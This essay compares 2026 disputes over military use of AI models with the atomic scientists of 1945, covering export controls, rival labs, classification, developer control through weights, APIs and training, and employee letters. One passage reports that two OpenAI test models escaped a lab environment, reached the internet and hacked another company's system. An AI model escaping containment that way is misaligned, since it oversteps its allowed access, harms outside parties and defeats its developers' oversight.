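The government can respond with compulsion. This is effective for a few weeks, because the government can take away a company's right to sell its own product, as it did to Anthropic through the export controls of June 2026. It is less effective over a longer period, because stopping sales does not give the government the use of the model, and a company with other income can afford to go to court.

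### Rivals

Of all the differences between the two cases, competition weakens an AI laboratory's position the most. Until about 1942 the physicists as a group were the only people in America who could have made the bomb, and a joint refusal might have stopped it. No AI company is in that position. Before the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, ASIS International reported that removing Claude would probably take at least three months, because operators would have to rearrange the data they fed into the models, rework how they shared it with intelligence agencies, and check that the replacements worked. The Pentagon ended up needing about seven months to replace Claude in its classified work. Anthropic's refusal therefore caused the Pentagon delay and extra work, but did not leave it without AI.

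Some developers also publish their model weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models. As these models get closer to the best private ones, a company achieves less by refusing a government, because the government can download a substitute.

The companies could recover some bargaining power by refusing together. Employees at Google and OpenAI proposed this in a February 2026 open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". "They're trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in," they wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The physicists' secrecy pact of 1939 had failed because Joliot refused to join. The Pentagon also needed only one company to break ranks, and OpenAI did so within hours. Turning to a company that breaks ranks is the government's strongest reply to a joint refusal because it requires no new legal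 power.

### Secrecy

Most Manhattan Project workers could not object to the bomb because they did not know about it, whereas AI employees know what they are building. Outsiders can also test many AI models by using them. In 1942 Oppenheimer's group had to check whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Their calculations ruled it out, but Ord points out that wartime secrecy prevented any outside review.

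The government could respond with classification. At present this would do little to restrict research, because the born-secret rule covers only nuclear subjects and Congress would have to extend it, but it would be effective at hiding how the military uses AI. More than 580 Google employees raised this problem in an April 2026 letter, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. They argued that Google cannot monitor its models on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, so "trust us" would be the only safeguard. An engineer may know exactly how a model works and still not know whether the military is using it to choose targets. This is a milder form of the compartmentalization that kept the 1943 discussion of Japanese targets from the scientists.

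### One decision or many

In July 1945 critics had to stop a single order before a particular date. The military uses AI models every day, and even a late objection can still affect the next use or the next version. But nobody can say when the important decision will be made.

In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' meeting, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment suggests that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment" and could instead spread gradually, as electricity and aviation did. If he is right, the public may not get a sudden proof of danger like the one that made the atomic scientists celebrities in 1945 and gave them a hearing in Congress.

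An "any lawful use" clause largely removes the difference, because the company agrees to all later lawful uses when it signs. It can reconsider only when the contract comes up for renewal or the customer wants something new. Employees who dislike a use therefore need to object before the company signs.

### What a developer can still control

The scientists of 1945 could not influence a bomb once the Army had it. An AI developer, by contrast, can keep the model weights on servers it controls and sell only access. Customers send requests and receive answers, usually through an API, a standard connection between programs. The developer can then monitor requests, block some, replace the model with a new version, or close a customer's account.

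AI companies have exercised real authority over who can use their products. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That decision was easy to defend in Washington, though, because the government wanted much the same thing.

OpenAI hoped to keep some control over military use as well. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) describes three of its ideas, citing a source familiar with them. The company would keep improving its security and monitoring as it learned from actual use. Researchers with security clearances would track what the military did and advise the government on risks. And the models would run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as autonomous weapons.

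Giving researchers security clearances would let them advise the government, which could end that role by withdrawing the clearances, as it did with Oppenheimer. Keeping the models in the cloud would give the company something closer to authority, because a weapon that has to work without a network connection could not use them. Axios expected the Pentagon to resist these ideas as too much private influence over government work.

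A usage policy is another means of control, but it depends on the others. A company can look for violations and act on them if it runs the servers, but otherwise it has only a contract to rely on.

Training has the least precedent in 1945, when no physicist could have built the Hiroshima bomb to work only against a naval base. AI developers train a model by rewarding some responses over others until it usually behaves as they want. They commonly teach it to put their rules above the customer's instructions, and the customer's instructions above an individual user's. They can also teach it to decline certain tasks whoever asks.

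This control is far from complete. Users find ways round a model's training, and participants in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting described models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two test models had escaped a lab environment, reached the internet and hacked another company's internal system (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). A developer that cannot always contain a model during its own tests cannot guarantee how the model will behave in a war. This supports Amodei's claim that AI is not reliable enough to control weapons, and it also gives commanders a reason to distrust limits they did not set and cannot fully test.

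The government can also object on principle that a company deciding whose instructions a model follows could put its own wishes above those of an elected government, and that voters cannot remove the company's managers. The government can respond by buying a different model, and the appeals court in Washington has let it exclude a supplier for training a model to refuse tasks. This is very effective for keeping companies' limits out of military systems, but much less so for getting a particular company's best work. A compulsory order to retrain a model would be legally uncertain and would depend on engineers who could resign.

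### If the government holds the weights

A developer loses much of this control when it hands over a copy of the weights. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company told the appeals court that once the Pentagon had deployed Claude, it had no visibility into the model, no technical means of controlling it and no "kill switch". Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) describes the 96-page filing as an answer to the claim that the company was a security risk. Anthropic therefore had an obvious reason to play down its control, but the judge in San Francisco also found that it could not enforce its two limits through the software.

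The usage policy survives as a promise, but the company would probably learn of a violation only from a leak or a news report.

The effects of training survive better because they are in the weights. A model that declines a task on the developer's servers will generally decline it on the Pentagon's. But whoever holds the weights can train them further, and removing a refusal usually takes far less computing power than building the model did. The government could have its own staff or another contractor do this unless the contract forbids it.

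The developer also keeps its say over the next model. The Army could have kept using the 1945 bomb designs for years without the Met Lab, but an AI model soon falls behind newer ones, so a customer who wants the best has to come back. An AI company therefore has more leverage when it threatens to withdraw than the Chicago scientists had. Competitors limit that leverage, because the Pentagon can get its next model from one of them.

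A contract does not always make clear who will have this control. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google said its agreement includes API access, but many details remain unclear. API access normally leaves the weights with whoever runs the servers. If those servers are on a closed government network, Google may be unable to see the requests even though the Pentagon never receives a copy of the weights in the ordinary sense.

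### Employees and their employers

The company has all these powers. Its employees can advise or leave, which puts them in much the same position as the scientists in Chicago, except that their own managers make the decision instead of the Army.

Employees of AI laboratories can leave more publicly than Joseph Rotblat could in 1944. Fortune (2026) reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon deal and publicly objected to surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation. OpenAI kept the contract, but Siegler notes that it quickly amended the documents and attributes this to the public backlash.

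Confidentiality agreements limit this freedom. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, complained that such agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", as The Hill reported. According to Engadget, they asked companies not to retaliate against critics, to support anonymous reporting of risks, to allow open criticism, and to stop using agreements that silence employees. Employees who break such an agreement may lose money or their careers, but they do not face the prison sentence that a Manhattan Project scientist risked by publishing secrets.

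The government could bring employees under secrecy law by giving them clearances and classified work. The comparison with the Manhattan Project's scientists would be strong for those employees, but it would not apply to the much larger number who build the models the company sells to everyone.

Automation could weaken employees more than secrecy does. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies, says that their employers believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they do automate it, a threat to resign will give employees less leverage. The Met Lab similarly lost its importance once DuPont had the lab's reactor design.

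### The letters of 2026

AI employees have organised several times in 2026, and their letters differ in what they asked for and from whom.

| | Szilard petition | "We Will Not Be Divided" | Letter to Google's chief executive | *Pacing the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 1945 | February 2026 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
| Signers | 70 | Nearly 900 in the end | More than 600 | 1,134 at launch |
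| Audience | President Truman | The heads of Google and OpenAI | Sundar Pichai | The US government |
| Request | No atomic attack unless Japan refused published terms | Refuse two military uses | Refuse classified military work | Help develop tools for slowing AI development |
| Publicity | Secret until 1958 | Public at once | In the press at once | Public at once |
| Result | Truman never saw it | OpenAI signed with the Pentagon | Google signed the same day | Support from OpenAI and Anthropic |

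Google and OpenAI employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter in solidarity with Anthropic. Axios counted more than 160 signers from Google and 40 from OpenAI on the letter's first Thursday evening, Engadget soon reported over 450, and Fortune later put the total at nearly 900. The organisers verified signatures but offered anonymity, which Szilard could not. Even 900 people are a small minority, since Google's parent company alone employs nearly 200,000. In March, employees of both companies also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, signing in a personal capacity.

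The April letter to Pichai is the closest match to Szilard's petition, because the signers objected to a specific decision that their superiors were about to make. They wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that more than 20 of them were directors or vice presidents. The press reported the letter on 27 April, and Google signed the contract at four o'clock that afternoon.

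Nobody could file this letter away unread, as Stimson's staff did with the petition, but Google signed anyway. In 2018 the company had given way when its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The Next Web notes that Google has since removed the language on weapons from its AI principles. The Pentagon had also punished Anthropic two months before Google signed, so refusing would have looked riskier than in 2018.

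*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signers, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers asked the US government to support work with other countries on technical and political means of controlling the pace of automated AI research. This request is closer to the Franck Report than to the petition. Franck's committee wanted international control before an arms race made it impossible, and the 2026 signers want countries and companies to be able to slow down together. One signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared AI that improves AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction".

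The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so an ordinary employee took little risk by joining them. OpenAI and Anthropic issued supportive statements, while Meta declined to comment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that none of the companies can slow down alone without falling behind, which is why they might welcome outside help. A rule that bound all of them would solve that problem, but if one company promised to turn down a Pentagon contract, a competitor would take the business.

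The request was also modest. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signers asked only for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a stop or a pause. Even so, they disagreed about it. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

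The atomic scientists' experience is a reason for caution about the companies' support. Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023) summarises a study of the years 1944 to 1951, which found that radical plans for international control can win broad support that is "tenuous and cynical". Such a plan would also be harder to enforce for AI. Inspectors can define how much uranium or plutonium matters for a bomb, but Panda notes that nobody can set a comparable threshold for computing power, because data and training methods matter too. So far the companies have endorsed developing tools that do not yet exist, and none of the reported terms of September's White House accord would slow anyone down.
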